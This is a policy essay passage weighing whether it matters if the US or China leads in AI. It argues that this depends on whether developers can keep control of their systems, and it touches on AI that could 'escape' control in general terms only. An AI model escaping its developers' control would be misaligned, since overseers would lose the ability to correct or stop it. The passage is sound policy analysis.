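The case for an American lead assumes that it matters a great deal who wins. Some people who fear losing control of AI more than they fear China doubt this. They argue that the Chinese Communist Party is determined to keep power, so it has a strong reason to stop an AI system that could escape its control. Its officials are already closely involved with the country's leading companies. Beijing has also put other goals ahead of AI progress, for example by discouraging purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips and publicising court rulings that protect workers whom AI might replace.

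On this view, the American government would probably act later, after a public scandal. Its own use of AI for war and surveillance also weakens the claim that only China would misuse a victory.

However, a government with a motive to stop dangerous AI may still fail to notice it. Officials in a one-party state may hide bad news from their superiors, as Soviet officials did after the Chernobyl accident. An American employee who discovered a dangerous system could tell a journalist, while a Chinese employee would have to report it privately and hope that someone senior would listen. Beijing may also have refused American chips because it wants to build a Chinese chip industry, not because it is willing to slow AI for safety.

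The small number of safety tests that Chinese laboratories have published is another reason for doubt.

How much the winner's nationality matters depends on whether people can control the AI they build. If they cannot, an escaped American system would be as dangerous as a Chinese one, and slowing both countries down matters more than which is first. If they can, the winner's government will decide how to use the most powerful technology in the world, so it matters a great deal whether voters can remove that government.
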